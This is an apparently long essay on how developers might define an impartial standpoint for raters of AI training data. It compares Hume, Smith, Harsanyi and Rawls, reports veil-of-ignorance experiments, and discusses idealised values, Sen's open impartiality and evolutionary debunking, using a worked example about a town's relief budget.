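To tell whether a story made raters too sympathetic, a developer needs some idea of how much sympathy an unbiased judge would feel. Firth's definition is the most demanding, since his ideal observer knows everything and has no ties to anyone. David Hume and Adam Smith, writing in eighteenth-century Scotland, described judges much closer to ordinary people. In the twentieth century, the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls imagined people who must choose without knowing whom the choice will help.

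| Definition | What the judge knows | What the judge lacks or sets aside | Whose feelings or interests count | How a verdict results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's general point of view | The usual effects of a type of character | Personal interests and ties, and how one case happened to turn out | Those of the person judged and the people who deal with that person | The judge feels pleasure or unease through sympathy with them |
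| Smith's impartial spectator | The facts that bear on the case | Any stake in the case or connection to those involved | Those of the person who acts and the people affected | The judge approves if they would share the feelings involved |
| Harsanyi's observer | How well each person would fare under each option | Which of these people they will be | Everyone's, equally | The option with the highest average wins |
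| Rawls's veil of ignorance | General facts about people and society | Their own position, abilities and values, and the odds of having any of them | Each chooser's own | The choosers agree on principles |

### Hume's general point of view

Hume thought that moral approval comes from sympathy, by which he meant the way feelings pass from one person to another. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he compared people to strings wound equally tight, where the motion of one spreads to the others.

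He saw an objection to this. People sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with compatriots than with foreigners, but they approve of the same qualities equally in China and in England. If approval came from sympathy, it should weaken with distance too.

Hume answers that people correct for distance. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody thinks it has become less beautiful. Similarly, people may feel more affection for a hard-working servant than for Marcus Brutus, whom they know only from history. They don't conclude that the servant is the better man, because they know they would admire Brutus more if they were equally close to him. Without such corrections, people would constantly contradict each other, and their own opinions would change whenever their situation did. They therefore adopt "steady and general points of view".

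In Hume's account, a judge takes up the impartial standpoint by setting aside their own interests and friendships and sympathising with those who deal with the person being judged. Hume admits that people's feelings often don't change to match, and that sometimes people correct only what they say. This is less of a problem for a developer, who collects what raters say.

Hume's judge evaluates character and treats a single act only as a sign of it. The judge considers a character's usual effects, so a generous person locked in a dungeon is still virtuous despite being unable to help anyone. Sayre-McCord (2014) explains in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment* that whose feelings count depends on the role of the person being judged. The judge assesses a parent mainly by the effects on the family, and a statesman by the effects on his own country, even if his policies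 harm its rivals.

For the relief budget, a rater who took Hume's point of view would ask what kind of adviser recommends saving the named child (A), and how such advisers usually affect the people who deal with them. An adviser who puts residents first will probably seem good if those people are the town's residents, but much worse if they include the families abroad who applied to the fund. An assistant with users in every country might deal with both groups, and Hume doesn't say what to do in that case.

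### Why Hume's judge isn't an ideal observer

Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, argues that Hume was not describing an ideal observer, and that Hume's standpoint is better. Many readers, including Firth and Rawls, had thought he was describing one. Hume's judge responds to the effects that someone's character usually has on a limited group, whereas an ideal observer responds to all the effects it actually has on everyone it affects.

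Sayre-McCord bases his argument on the purpose of a shared moral standard, which is to resolve conflicts between people. These conflicts don't arise only from selfishness. Two parents may quarrel because each sympathises with their own child. Appealing to an ideal observer wouldn't help them much, because each would have to guess its reaction, and Sayre-McCord expects people's guesses to repeat their original disagreements. For instance, a townsperson who believes that foreign relief programmes waste money would expect the ideal observer to know this and choose A.

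He accepts that the matter is open to debate, because people's best estimates of an ideal observer's reaction might be enough to settle their conflicts. He also considers critics who think pleasure matters regardless of whose it is and would therefore object to counting only a limited group. He replies on Hume's behalf that these critics have to explain why people should care about anyone for whom they feel no sympathy or other concern.

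The argument is convincing about knowledge, because raters can judge the usual effects of an adviser's flattery much more reliably than they can trace every consequence of one flattering answer. But it gives less reason to limit who counts. In the relief case, raters have the figures for all twenty-one children and can include those abroad as easily as the one in the town. A developer who leaves out the children abroad needs a reason other than making the standard easier to use.

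### Smith's impartial spectator

Smith also based moral judgement on sympathy, but in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he held that sympathy comes more from imagining someone's situation than from noticing what they feel. His spectator can therefore feel something on behalf of a person who doesn't feel it. Sayre-McCord quotes Smith's example of someone who has lost their reason and doesn't realise how badly off they are. An onlooker is distressed because they imagine being in that condition while still able to understand it. In the relief case, a spectator could fear for the children abroad even if none of them knew about the danger.

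The spectator judges an act in two ways. An act is proper if the spectator, imagining the same circumstances, would share the feelings that led to it. It deserves reward or blame if the spectator would share the gratitude or resentment of the people affected. If the official chooses A, the spectator imagines her concern for the sick child, his parents' gratitude, and the resentment of a mother abroad who learns that the money could have protected her son. Smith adds that whether people share such resentment depends partly on how proper they think the act was. A spectator who thinks an official may put her own town first will sympathise less with the mother's resentment.

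People construct this spectator gradually. They notice that others judge them and learn to see themselves through others' eyes, but find that real onlookers are often ignorant or biased. They also want to deserve praise, so undeserved praise, such as applause for something they didn't do, doesn't satisfy them. They therefore start to imagine an onlooker who knows the facts and has no connection with either side.

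Ben-Moshe argues in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that this standard goes beyond every individual's point of view without going beyond the human one. Unlike Firth's observer, Smith's spectator needs to know only what a case requires. Ben-Moshe concedes that a complicated political decision might require more knowledge than any human could have, but replies that many moral theories, including utilitarianism, have the same problem.

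A spectator constructed this way might adopt the prejudices of its society. Ben-Moshe therefore describes two stages. At first, people imagine a spectator who is fair by their own society's standards, which may exclude some people altogether. A slaveholder, for example, might be scrupulously fair to other slaveholders. He can get past those standards by learning more about the people he enslaves and imagining himself in their situation. If he begins to take their interests into account, he can better imagine being one of them, and may come to see their interests as equal to his own.

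Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who later campaigned against the slave trade. In 1788 Newton described sleeping safely in African towns with only a mat for a door, and said that people who justified slavery by calling Africans savages were misinformed. His case makes the process believable, though Ben-Moshe acknowledges that it may not work for everyone.

*An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (Ben-Moshe, 2023) distinguishes imagining oneself in another person's situation from imagining being that person. If Ruth imagines herself in a village abroad, she may mostly notice that it has no hospital like the one at home. To imagine being a mother who has always lived there, Ruth would need to know what that mother fears and whom she relies on. The experiments by Eyal and colleagues suggest that Ruth would learn more by asking the mother.

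Smith provides no formula for turning these considerations into a decision. Ben-Moshe stresses that the spectator isn't meant to maximise overall benefit, and that seeing everyone's interests as equal doesn't mean adding them together. Two sincere spectators could therefore disagree about local loyalty, just as two of Firth's observers could. Asking raters to imagine Smith's spectator might make them more thoughtful about the families abroad, but it probably won't make them all agree.

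### Would the standard pass its own test?

Hume and Smith both thought that a good moral standard should be acceptable when judged by that same standard. Other kinds of standard don't have to meet this condition. As Sayre-McCord points out, the standard for judging colours doesn't itself have a colour. But if people found their way of making moral judgements morally objectionable, they would have a reason to change it.

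The test is too easy for Smith's spectator if it asks only whether the spectator approves of its own reactions. For Smith, approving of a feeling means noticing that one would share it, and the spectator already shares its own. Sayre-McCord suggests asking whether the spectator would approve of people *relying* on its reactions when they make moral judgements, which it might not. Passing the test wouldn't independently support the standard, but failing would reveal a serious fault.

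A developer could put a similar question to raters. A rater might conclude that an impartial judge would protect the twenty children abroad (B), but would want a town's own adviser to be loyal to the town. Training the adviser on that rater's impartial verdicts would then go against the impartial standpoint.

### Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's circumstances and tastes, and chooses the option that offers the best prospects. Self-interest then leads to impartiality, so the observer doesn't need sympathy in Hume's or Smith's sense.

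Suppose there are n people and u_i is how well person i would fare under an option, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. The observer has a 1/n chance of being each person. A rational chooser, on the usual theory, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results:

W = (1/n) × (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n)

W is the average, and the observer picks the option with the highest W. When all the options affect the same number of people, that option also has the highest total.

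In the relief case, a child who survives lives 40 more years. Under A, the 10% risk to each child abroad remains, so each of them can expect 0.9 × 40 = 36 more years.

| Option | Named child | Each of the 20 children abroad | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | (40 + 20 × 36)/21 = 36.2 | 36 |
| B | 0 | 40 | (0 + 20 × 40)/21 = 38.1 | 0 |

Harsanyi's observer picks B, which gives a 20 in 21 chance of surviving, compared with 19 in 21 under A. Each child either lives 40 more years or dies, so the choice doesn't depend on treating years of life as an exact measure of how well someone fares, or on the observer being willing to take risks, since even a very cautious person would take the better chance.

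Most questions people ask an assistant are harder to put into the formula. Someone would have to decide how much worse losing a job is than losing a friend for people with different tastes. A rater also needs to accept that an average is the right thing to maximise. Many objections to Harsanyi's observer concern cases where a small gain for many people outweighs a terrible loss for one.

### Rawls's veil and the maximin rule

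Rawls proposed the "veil of ignorance" in *A Theory of Justice*. People behind the veil choose principles for the society they will live in. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, they don't know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities, education or psychological dispositions. They do know the interests that people share as free and equal moral persons, and Rawls allows them general knowledge about how societies work.

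Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls also doesn't tell the choosers their odds of ending up in each position. He thought that people who couldn't estimate the risks, and who had to live with the result, would want to protect themselves against the worst outcome. This leads to the maximin rule, under which they choose the option whose worst-off person does best.

In the relief case, maximin selects A because the worst-placed child expects 36 years under A and none under B. The number of children abroad makes no difference. If B protected 2,000 children and so prevented 200 deaths on average, the lowest figures would still be 36 and 0. This insensitivity to numbers is hard to accept, and Harsanyi's average avoids it.

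This result also depends on comparing the children's expected outcomes rather than their actual ones. If nobody intervenes abroad, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the twenty dies. In that case, the worst-off child gets no more years under either option, so maximin ranks the two options equally. A common refinement breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off child, then the one after that. Applied to actual outcomes, this rule gives the same answer as an all-knowing observer who counts lives, so it most likely favours B. A developer who asked raters to "help whoever is worst off" would therefore have to specify whether someone facing a 10% risk counts as slightly unlucky or whether some of those at risk already count as the worst off.

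If the official can use a lottery, it is better than either option under maximin. Suppose she chooses A with probability 10/11 and B with probability 1/11. The named child then expects 40 × 10/11 = 36.4 years, and each child abroad expects the same, 36 × 10/11 + 40 × 1/11 = 36.4. This is slightly more than the 36 years that the worst-placed get under A. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in intensive care for newborn babies, mentions philosophers who would toss a coin to decide whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one. The overwhelming majority of respondents chose to save the larger number.

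Rawls didn't intend maximin for single choices, so none of this is quite his own verdict. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes the principles he thought people would choose: equal basic liberties for everyone, fair equality of opportunity, and social and economic inequalities only if these most benefit the least advantaged. The principles apply to society's main institutions, which Rawls called its basic structure. Scholars disagree about whether this includes private companies. Some restrict it to institutions with legal power to coerce people, while others go by how profound an institution's effects are.

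A question closer to Rawls's would be which rule should govern relief funds in general. If every town helped only its own residents, children in towns too poor to have a fund would be the worst off. People who didn't know where they would live might therefore prefer a rule that sends money wherever it prevents the most deaths, even though A is the maximin choice in the single case.

### Experiments on veil reasoning

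Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested a simple version of the veil in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. Participants read a dilemma and said what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the people in it. In a footbridge dilemma where pushing one person would save five, for example, they would have a five in six chance of being saved by the push. They then judged the ordinary version of the same dilemma. Participants who did this exercise first were more likely to favour the option that helped more people. They were also more likely to choose the more effective of two charities for a real donation.

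Participants had equal odds of being each person, so their position was closer to that of Harsanyi's observer than to that of someone behind Rawls's veil. Maximin would also have given them little guidance in the footbridge dilemma, since somebody dies whatever they choose.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, studied a choice where the worst-off could do better. Gabriel, a co-author, had earlier proposed using the veil to choose general principles for AI, which the public can understand and debate more easily than thousands of individual ratings.

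Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money. Some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the richest fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others found out only afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants thought they were people.

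| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Participants read about the harvest | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | The same task with a larger sample | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a live game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | The options were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No reliable effect |

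An odds ratio above 1 means people behind the veil were more likely to help the disadvantaged. If half of those who knew their field chose to help, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, since the estimate of 9.3 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 2.7 to 37.6.

The fifth study's result matters for anyone who writes instructions for raters. When participants saw charts of who would get what but no verbal descriptions, the veil no longer reliably changed their choice. The researchers suggest that people need words to reason about moral principles. The phrase "most disadvantaged" may instead have prompted participants to think about fairness, and the veil may have made them more willing to act on it.

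### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues concluded that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%, and their political views for 2.5% or less.

This comparison is somewhat biased towards fairness. Participants explained their choice after making it and seeing the result, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons. An explanation of a particular choice should also predict that choice better than a general questionnaire about risk does. The fourth study also raises doubts about the fairness explanation, because people behind the veil still favoured the disadvantaged when they knew the other players were programs, which can't benefit from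 fair treatment. They may have been protecting themselves, or following a rule they would normally apply to people.

The experiments don't clearly show that Rawls was right and Harsanyi wrong. If extra trees matter less to someone who already has many, helping the poor can also give the higher average value. Suppose one field yields 4 trees and another yields 36, and the assistant can add 5 to the poor field or 8 to the rich one. If the value of a harvest is the square root of the number of trees, helping the poor field gives an average of (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5, and helping the rich one gives (2 + 6.6)/2 = 4.3. Harsanyi's observer would help the poor field, even though this produces fewer trees. However, this effect was probably small in the experiments, because the maximum harvesting bonus was only £1.50 and few people would value the first fifty pence of it much more than the last.

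Other studies have found support for compromises. Weidinger and colleagues cite work by Frohlich and co-authors in which people wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total. In the relief case, any guaranteed minimum above 0 and up to 36 expected years would mean choosing A.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choice once they knew how it affected them. After the harvest, participants got a new field and chose again for an imaginary further round. The main test was whether they kept to their choice when the new field gave them a selfish reason to switch. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged and then moved to a rich field, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field from the start. Among people who had chosen to maximise the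 harvest and then moved to a poor field, few in either group kept to their choice (29% and 33%).

The two groups aren't similar enough for this comparison to show that the veil produces judgements people endorse on reflection. Participants who knew they had a poor field may have voted to help poor fields only out of self-interest, and would naturally change their vote on getting a rich one. People behind the veil couldn't have chosen for that reason. The 66% is still impressive, since these participants kept to a principle that would now disadvantage them, but the gap of 36 percentage points exaggerates how much the veil increased their commitment. The second choice was also hypothetical.

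The participants lived in the United Kingdom and chose between two principles in a game about trees. The researchers told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that they would like the study repeated with other uses of AI and in a wider range of cultures. In their paper, they also suggest testing more principles, such as giving everybody equal help.

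### Putting raters behind a veil

The developer's instructions would largely determine which kind of impartiality the ratings reflect. Raters told to "imagine that you have an equal chance of being any of these 21 children" are in the position of Harsanyi's observer and should favour B. Raters told to "imagine that you could be any of these children, and you don't know the odds" could apply maximin and might favour A. Raters could follow either instruction carefully, and the developer might describe both sets of ratings as coming from behind a veil of ignorance.

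Imagined ignorance may also be weaker than real ignorance. In the harvesting studies, participants behind the veil really didn't know which field they would get. Ruth knows that she isn't one of the twenty-one children and that she lives in the town, and this may influence her even if she is told to forget it. Hiding the location of each child would help, but it would also prevent her from considering whether the town has special duties. *Unit 5*, a textbook chapter on justice, similarly concedes to critics of Rawls that the veil on its own leads people to ignore too much of the real world, though it concludes that looking at a question from other points of view can still correct their biases.

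Developers could create some real ignorance by asking people about rules before anyone knows whom the rules will help. For instance, people from many towns could choose a rule for relief funds before the next emergency. They would know roughly how rich their own town was, but not whose child would fall ill.

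## Whether a privileged standpoint can be defined without partiality

Delegates from many towns could agree on a rule for relief funds before the next emergency, but someone would first have to decide which towns to invite, what to tell the delegates and how long to let them talk. Each decision could change the rule. A developer who treats the result as the right rule, and not just the one these delegates happened to choose, is treating the delegates' standpoint as privileged, meaning that its verdicts have authority over those of all other standpoints.

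The following argument concludes that nobody can define a privileged standpoint without relying on somebody's values:

1. Someone has to specify the standpoint by saying what the judge knows, how the judge reflects and whose interests the judge considers.
2. Other specifications would give different verdicts, so this one needs a justification.
3. The justification appeals to nobody's attitudes, to attitudes that people actually have, or to attitudes that they would have after some process of improvement.
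4. If it appeals to nobody's attitudes, it leaves many different specifications equally good.
5. If it appeals to actual attitudes, it brings in the values of the people who hold them.
6. If it appeals to improved attitudes, it depends on an earlier choice of how to improve them, and that choice needs a justification too.
7. So no specification is both privileged and free of anyone's values.

Most of the reasoning comes from an essay on idealised values by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He criticises a view he had found attractive himself, that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value.

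Someone who believes in a moral truth independent of anyone's attitudes can escape the argument in principle. For them, a standpoint is privileged if it reveals that truth, just as a watch is good if it shows the right time, which is the comparison behind Enoch's challenge. But they would still have to find out which standpoint reveals it, and people who disagree about the relief budget will probably disagree about that too.

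A standpoint can rely on someone's values without being partial. For example, a judge who likes simple principles brings a value to the relief case without favouring anyone. Partiality comes from more specific choices about whose interests count, how to compare one person's life with another's, and which feelings to treat as biases.

### What full information leaves open

Full information seems the most promising way to justify a standpoint without appealing to anyone's attitudes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing. Alfred would stop caring about its happiness if he knew this, so the information would correct a mistake by his own standards. Carlsmith also considers the more general argument that a judge who knows everything has no reason to put off a decision in the hope of learning more.

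These are good reasons to inform a judge, but most conflicts of values aren't like Alfred's mistake. Ruth wants the town to look after its own children, and she also wants public money to prevent as many deaths as possible. Even if she knew exactly how many children abroad would die as a result of putting the town's children first, she couldn't work out from that number whether loyalty justified those deaths.

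A judge who knew everything would be very unlike the human rater. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls "galaxy Joe". In galaxy Joe's ideal world, light bounces in enormously complicated patterns between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain its appeal to an ordinary human, though he suggests it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe replies that the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could create this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

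If Carlsmith went through the changes that produced galaxy Joe, he would agree with galaxy Joe. But he would also come to agree with a skilled brainwasher, so his eventual agreement can't be enough to make a judge trustworthy. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or something may have gone wrong as his mind grew, and more facts wouldn't settle which.

The order in which someone learns things could also affect what they end up valuing. Carlsmith describes a novel that turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. Suppose an altruist reads the novel first, becomes an egoist, and then reads everything else. A copy of the same altruist reads it last, after a lifetime of caring for other people. Both end up knowing everything, but they may value quite different things.

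Philosophers usually give the idealised judge traits beyond knowledge of the facts, such as a vivid imagination, empathy or calm. Carlsmith asks why a judge should decide in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one", and facts alone don't answer this. He raises a similar problem for reflective equilibrium, where someone has to decide how much simplicity matters compared with fidelity to intuition. In science, people might prefer simple theories because they are more often true, but this reason doesn't apply in ethics if there is no independent truth for a theory to match.

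### Choosing a process that people trust

A developer could instead let people's own attitudes determine how to idealise their judgement. If Ruth trusts conversation with the people affected more than solitary study, the developer would use such conversation to idealise her judgement.

A rater may not have a settled view about which process should be used to idealise her feedback. Carlsmith compares the problem to telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on them using the best system. Even if the rater clearly prefers one process, giving that preference priority over her others requires a reason. In another of his examples, Harriet enjoys the thought of her colleague suffering but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with her wish, probably because cruelty is bad and not because a desire about a desire always deserves more weight.

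A further problem with treating Ruth's present trust in a process as final is that she could then be mistaken about everything except how to correct her mistakes. If someone prefers to stop listening after hearing one side, their idealised self would have heard only one side. The objection that this person would choose a better process if they knew more relies on their improved attitudes rather than their present ones.

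A person's approval of a process they have been through is too weak a test of whether the process is good. The test usefully excludes processes that people reject afterwards, but far too many others pass. After a month with people who value local loyalty, Ruth might approve of that month because it taught her what neighbours owe each other. If she had spent the month with families abroad, she might approve of that because it taught her to care about strangers. A brainwashed person could approve just as strongly of having been brainwashed.

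Checking each step more carefully has no natural stopping point. Carlsmith imagines a rule that ten copies of him must think about every step for a thousand years, then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. In practice a developer stops when the money runs out, which is a good reason to stop but gives the result no special authority.

Giving up on a single definition doesn't avoid the argument about partiality. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues criticise universal accounts of human values because these can present the opinions of a few as everyone's. They want developers to record how values vary between situations. For example, wrongly approving a loan can push someone into debt, while wrongly ruling out an illness can leave it untreated, so helping the worst-off means avoiding different errors in each case. But they also say that attention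 to situations needs a normative basis, and they offer a form of utilitarianism as an example. People who reject utilitarianism would ask why it should be the basis.

### Convergence and vagueness

The best reply to all of this may be that the choice of process matters less than it seems, because nearly every reasonable way of informing and improving people might lead them to similar conclusions. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to torture cats, however much they disagreed about other things. Nobody has to choose between these selves on questions where they agree.

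A developer can test for this on a small scale. One group of raters could study the relief case individually, another could discuss it together, and a third could question the families involved. If every group rejected an answer recommending that the official spend the money on a statue, the developer could be fairly confident in rejecting it. If the groups disagreed about A and B, the developer would learn that the process affects the verdict.

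Even agreement would depend partly on which processes the developer considered reasonable. The developer would exclude brainwashing, which takes some judgement about what separates it from education. That judgement is easy in extreme cases but much harder with the egoist novel.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay also pointed out that deferring to a process in the hope of convergence can be risky. Someone with no firm views has little to lose, but someone deeply convinced that every child matters equally could lose a value they think worth fighting for, and the process that changed their mind might have been fairly arbitrary.

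Where processes diverge, some standpoints can still be clearly worse than others, even if none is clearly best. Many useful concepts are vague, and Carlsmith notes that there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly who counts as bald. A judge who has read the figures is better placed than one who hasn't, even if nobody can define perfect information.

That gives a standard for the clear cases but no answer for the rest. This is a problem for training because a reward model scores every response, including those in the vague region. Someone whose process leaves responses A and B unranked still has to decide whether to score them equally, leave the comparison out or ask somebody else. Equal scores would imply indifference between the two, though perhaps none of the judges is indifferent.

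### Whose children count

In "Open and Closed Impartiality" (2002), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked whose views an impartial procedure should consult. Under closed impartiality, only members of a fixed group take part, and the procedure prevents any member from favouring themselves. Under open impartiality, people outside the group also contribute judgements. Sen's main example of closed impartiality was Rawls's theory, in which the members of a society choose principles for themselves.

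In the relief case, Harsanyi's observer picks the option with the highest average for the group. If the group is only the town's children, the observer chooses A, because the named child gets 40 years under A and none under B, while the town's other children fare the same either way. Including the children abroad changes the choice to B.

| Children counted | Average years under A | Average years under B | Result |
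|---|---|---|---|
| The named child only | 40 | 0 | A |
| The named child and 10 abroad | 36.4 | 36.4 | Equal |
| The named child and all 20 abroad | 36.2 | 38.1 | B |

B gives each child abroad 4 more expected years than A does, while A gives the named child 40 more than B does, so the judge prefers B once the group includes more than ten of the children abroad. In all three rows, the judge can be fair to everyone in the group, and the partiality comes from whoever chose who belongs to it.

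Sen called the failure to consider outsiders whom a decision affects "exclusionary neglect". He also identified "procedural parochialism", the inability of a closed procedure to correct a prejudice that the whole group shares. He took an example from Adam Smith, the ancient Greeks' acceptance of killing newborn babies. If everybody in a society regards a custom as normal, hiding people's positions from them won't lead anyone to question it.

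If the townspeople count the interests of the children abroad, they no longer neglect those children, but their view may still be parochial. They could give every child equal weight and still choose A because they all believe, wrongly, that foreign clinics waste their money. To find the error, they would need to hear from someone who doesn't share the belief.

A group's decision can also change who belongs to it. If the official could resettle the twenty children in the town, they would belong to the group only under that option. The town would have to decide whether they belonged before it could decide whether to bring them in. Sen called this kind of problem "inclusionary incoherence".

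Sen traced the idea of open impartiality to Smith's impartial spectator. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen’s account*, accept that this isn't quite faithful to Smith. Smith's spectator is an imagined figure whom people consult about their own conduct, while Sen's spectators are real people who take part in public discussion. Sen's spectators are closer to the actual onlooker Smith called the "man without" than to the "man within".

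Bréban and Gilardone also discuss Ian Shapiro's objection that Sen never explains why hearing outsiders would make people more impartial, if neither self-interest nor coercion drives the change. They answer with Smith's account of sympathy, on which people gradually adjust their judgements in response to how onlookers react. This makes the change easier to understand but doesn't guarantee that people become more impartial, because onlookers have prejudices too and people might adopt some of them.

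In *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, Elmore (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for the openness Sen wanted. If so, Sen's criticism applies to particular uses of the veil of ignorance, not to the veil itself. Raters behind the veil could come from many countries, for instance, though a developer would still have to recruit them.

Open impartiality is an improvement because it lets people challenge their own exclusion, but it doesn't define a final group. Somebody has to choose which outsiders to consult, and some of those with interests at stake, such as infants, animals and people not yet born, can't speak for themselves.

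### Comparing other people's lives

Even a judge who counts everyone has to compare how much different people gain and lose. This was easy in the relief case, because all the figures were in expected years of life. Suppose instead that an assistant advises the town on whether to fund a music school or a climbing centre, and that the choice matters to two residents, a violinist and a climber. The ratings are invented.

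| Resident | Music school | Climbing centre | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | 10 | 2 | School, by 8 |
| Climber | 4 | 10 | Centre, by 6 |

The school has the higher total, 14 against 12. But a person's choices, including choices between gambles, don't determine the size of the units on that person's scale. Multiplying both of the climber's numbers by 1.5 gives 6 and 15, which describe the same preferences, but the centre then has the higher total, 17 against 16. To choose, the observer needs some way to compare the violinist's units with the climber's.

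One approach is to ask the observer which person they would rather be, and with which facility. An observer who loves music might find the violinist's life with a school especially attractive. The observer's tastes have then affected the result, even though the observer has no relationship with either resident and doesn't know which of them they will become.

Harsanyi answered that tastes have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and that observers who took all of these causes into account would make the same comparisons, because the same basic psychological laws apply to everybody. The philosopher John Broome objected that the cause of a preference differs from its object. When Ruth considers being a climber who grew up in the mountains, the mountain childhood becomes part of the life she is judging, but her own childhood still causes her judgement. Another observer could therefore judge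 the same life differently.

A defender could say that the observer only has to judge how well off each person would be, not which of them it would prefer to be. That removes the observer's tastes, but the judgement still requires a theory of what makes a life go well. If pleasure is all that matters, the answer might favour the violinist, and if achievement matters too, it might favour the climber. The theory would be impartial in applying to everyone, but people who live by different ideals would reasonably ask who chose it.

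Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 avoids choosing a theory. The violinist and the climber then each stand to gain 1, and the options tie. But it also gives a person facing agony the same range as a person facing mild boredom. Some comparison of lives seems unavoidable, and Rosati's worry that nobody can understand every life from the inside makes it doubtful that one judge could compare them perfectly.

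### Which loyalties to remove

Developers who want impartial ratings may try to identify and discard the biased ones, and evolutionary debunking arguments offer a possible test. Such an argument holds that natural selection gave people some value for reasons unrelated to its truth, so they aren't justified in holding it. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

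If these arguments work, they could affect whose preferences an AI system should follow. Dale and Saad suggest that developers might exclude people whose preferences turn out to depend thoroughly on debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups. The same reasoning could also bring in new groups, such as digital minds, if people deny them moral standing only because of a bias inherited from ancestral conditions.

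Suppose 70 of 100 town raters choose A. Fifty of them do so simply because the child is one of theirs, and the other 20 because they think residents' taxes should protect residents. If the developer removes the 50, B wins by 30 to 20 and the town's verdict reverses. But some distant raters may have chosen B because they identify with the children abroad. If the developer removed those raters as well, the distant group's verdict might move towards A. Correcting only for the townspeople's loyalty would therefore be partial.

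The developer also has to decide which evolved tendencies are suspect. Dale and Saad mention Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's claim that evolution undermines egoistic values but leaves universal benevolence intact. Dale and Saad also raise the possibility that evolution favoured some beliefs about fairness because these helped people cooperate and survive. Anyone who debunks loyalty but not fairness therefore needs a reason other than already believing that fairness is more important. The most ambitious debunking arguments target all moral values and would leave the developer nothing from which to build a better standpoint.

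Dale and Saad warn that an AI system could apply the method too broadly. A system that learned to reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribalism might also reject "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family". It might then treat a mother's wish to sit with her sick son as a bias, and advise her to visit whichever child in the hospital had the fewest visitors.

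Few people would call that advice impartial in any sense worth wanting. The best reply is that an impartial judge can approve of some partiality, as Kawall pointed out for the ideal observer. Children usually do better when particular adults love them and know them well. A judge who cared equally about every child could therefore want parents, including the mother, to give their own children special attention.

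For the relief budget, the judge has to decide how much local loyalty to allow. If a resident's years count k times as much as an outsider's, A's advantage is worth 40k and B's is worth 80, so A wins only if k is greater than 2. An impartial judge who allowed a town a k of 1.5 would still choose B, while one who allowed 3 would choose A. The judge may also distinguish between roles. A parent spending her savings on her son has a stronger claim to favour him than an official has to favour a neighbour with public money, particularly if children in poorer towns have no fund of their own.

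This reply defends partiality towards friends and family against the debunking argument without justifying every preference for one's own group. However, it means we can no longer expect impartiality alone to determine the answer, because two judges with no ties to anyone could disagree about whether k should be 1.5 or 3, just as two of Firth's ideal observers could.

It also leaves a good reason to be cautious about raters who have a stake. The named child's aunt may be right that towns should look after their own, but her rating is weak evidence for that view, because she would probably have chosen A even if it were false. A developer can exclude her without concluding that loyalty is a mistake, and then ask people with no connection to the child how much loyalty a town may show.

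### Using several standpoints at once

If no single judge should decide alone, a developer could let several judges decide together. Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which would act only if a majority or all of its members agreed. In a simple version, one model reasons as a utilitarian, another as a believer in moral duties and a third as a defender of common-sense morality. Dale and Saad suggest testing the parliament by offering it a slightly larger budget in exchange for killing a person who, unknown to the members, is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes against the killing.

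Dale and Saad mainly wanted to stop a powerful system from doing something terrible after encountering a persuasive argument. Members with different outlooks are unlikely to fall for the same bad argument, and people can usually correct a failure to act. This protects against any one standpoint's worst errors. But they concede that the approach is much less appealing when waiting is dangerous, as in highway driving.

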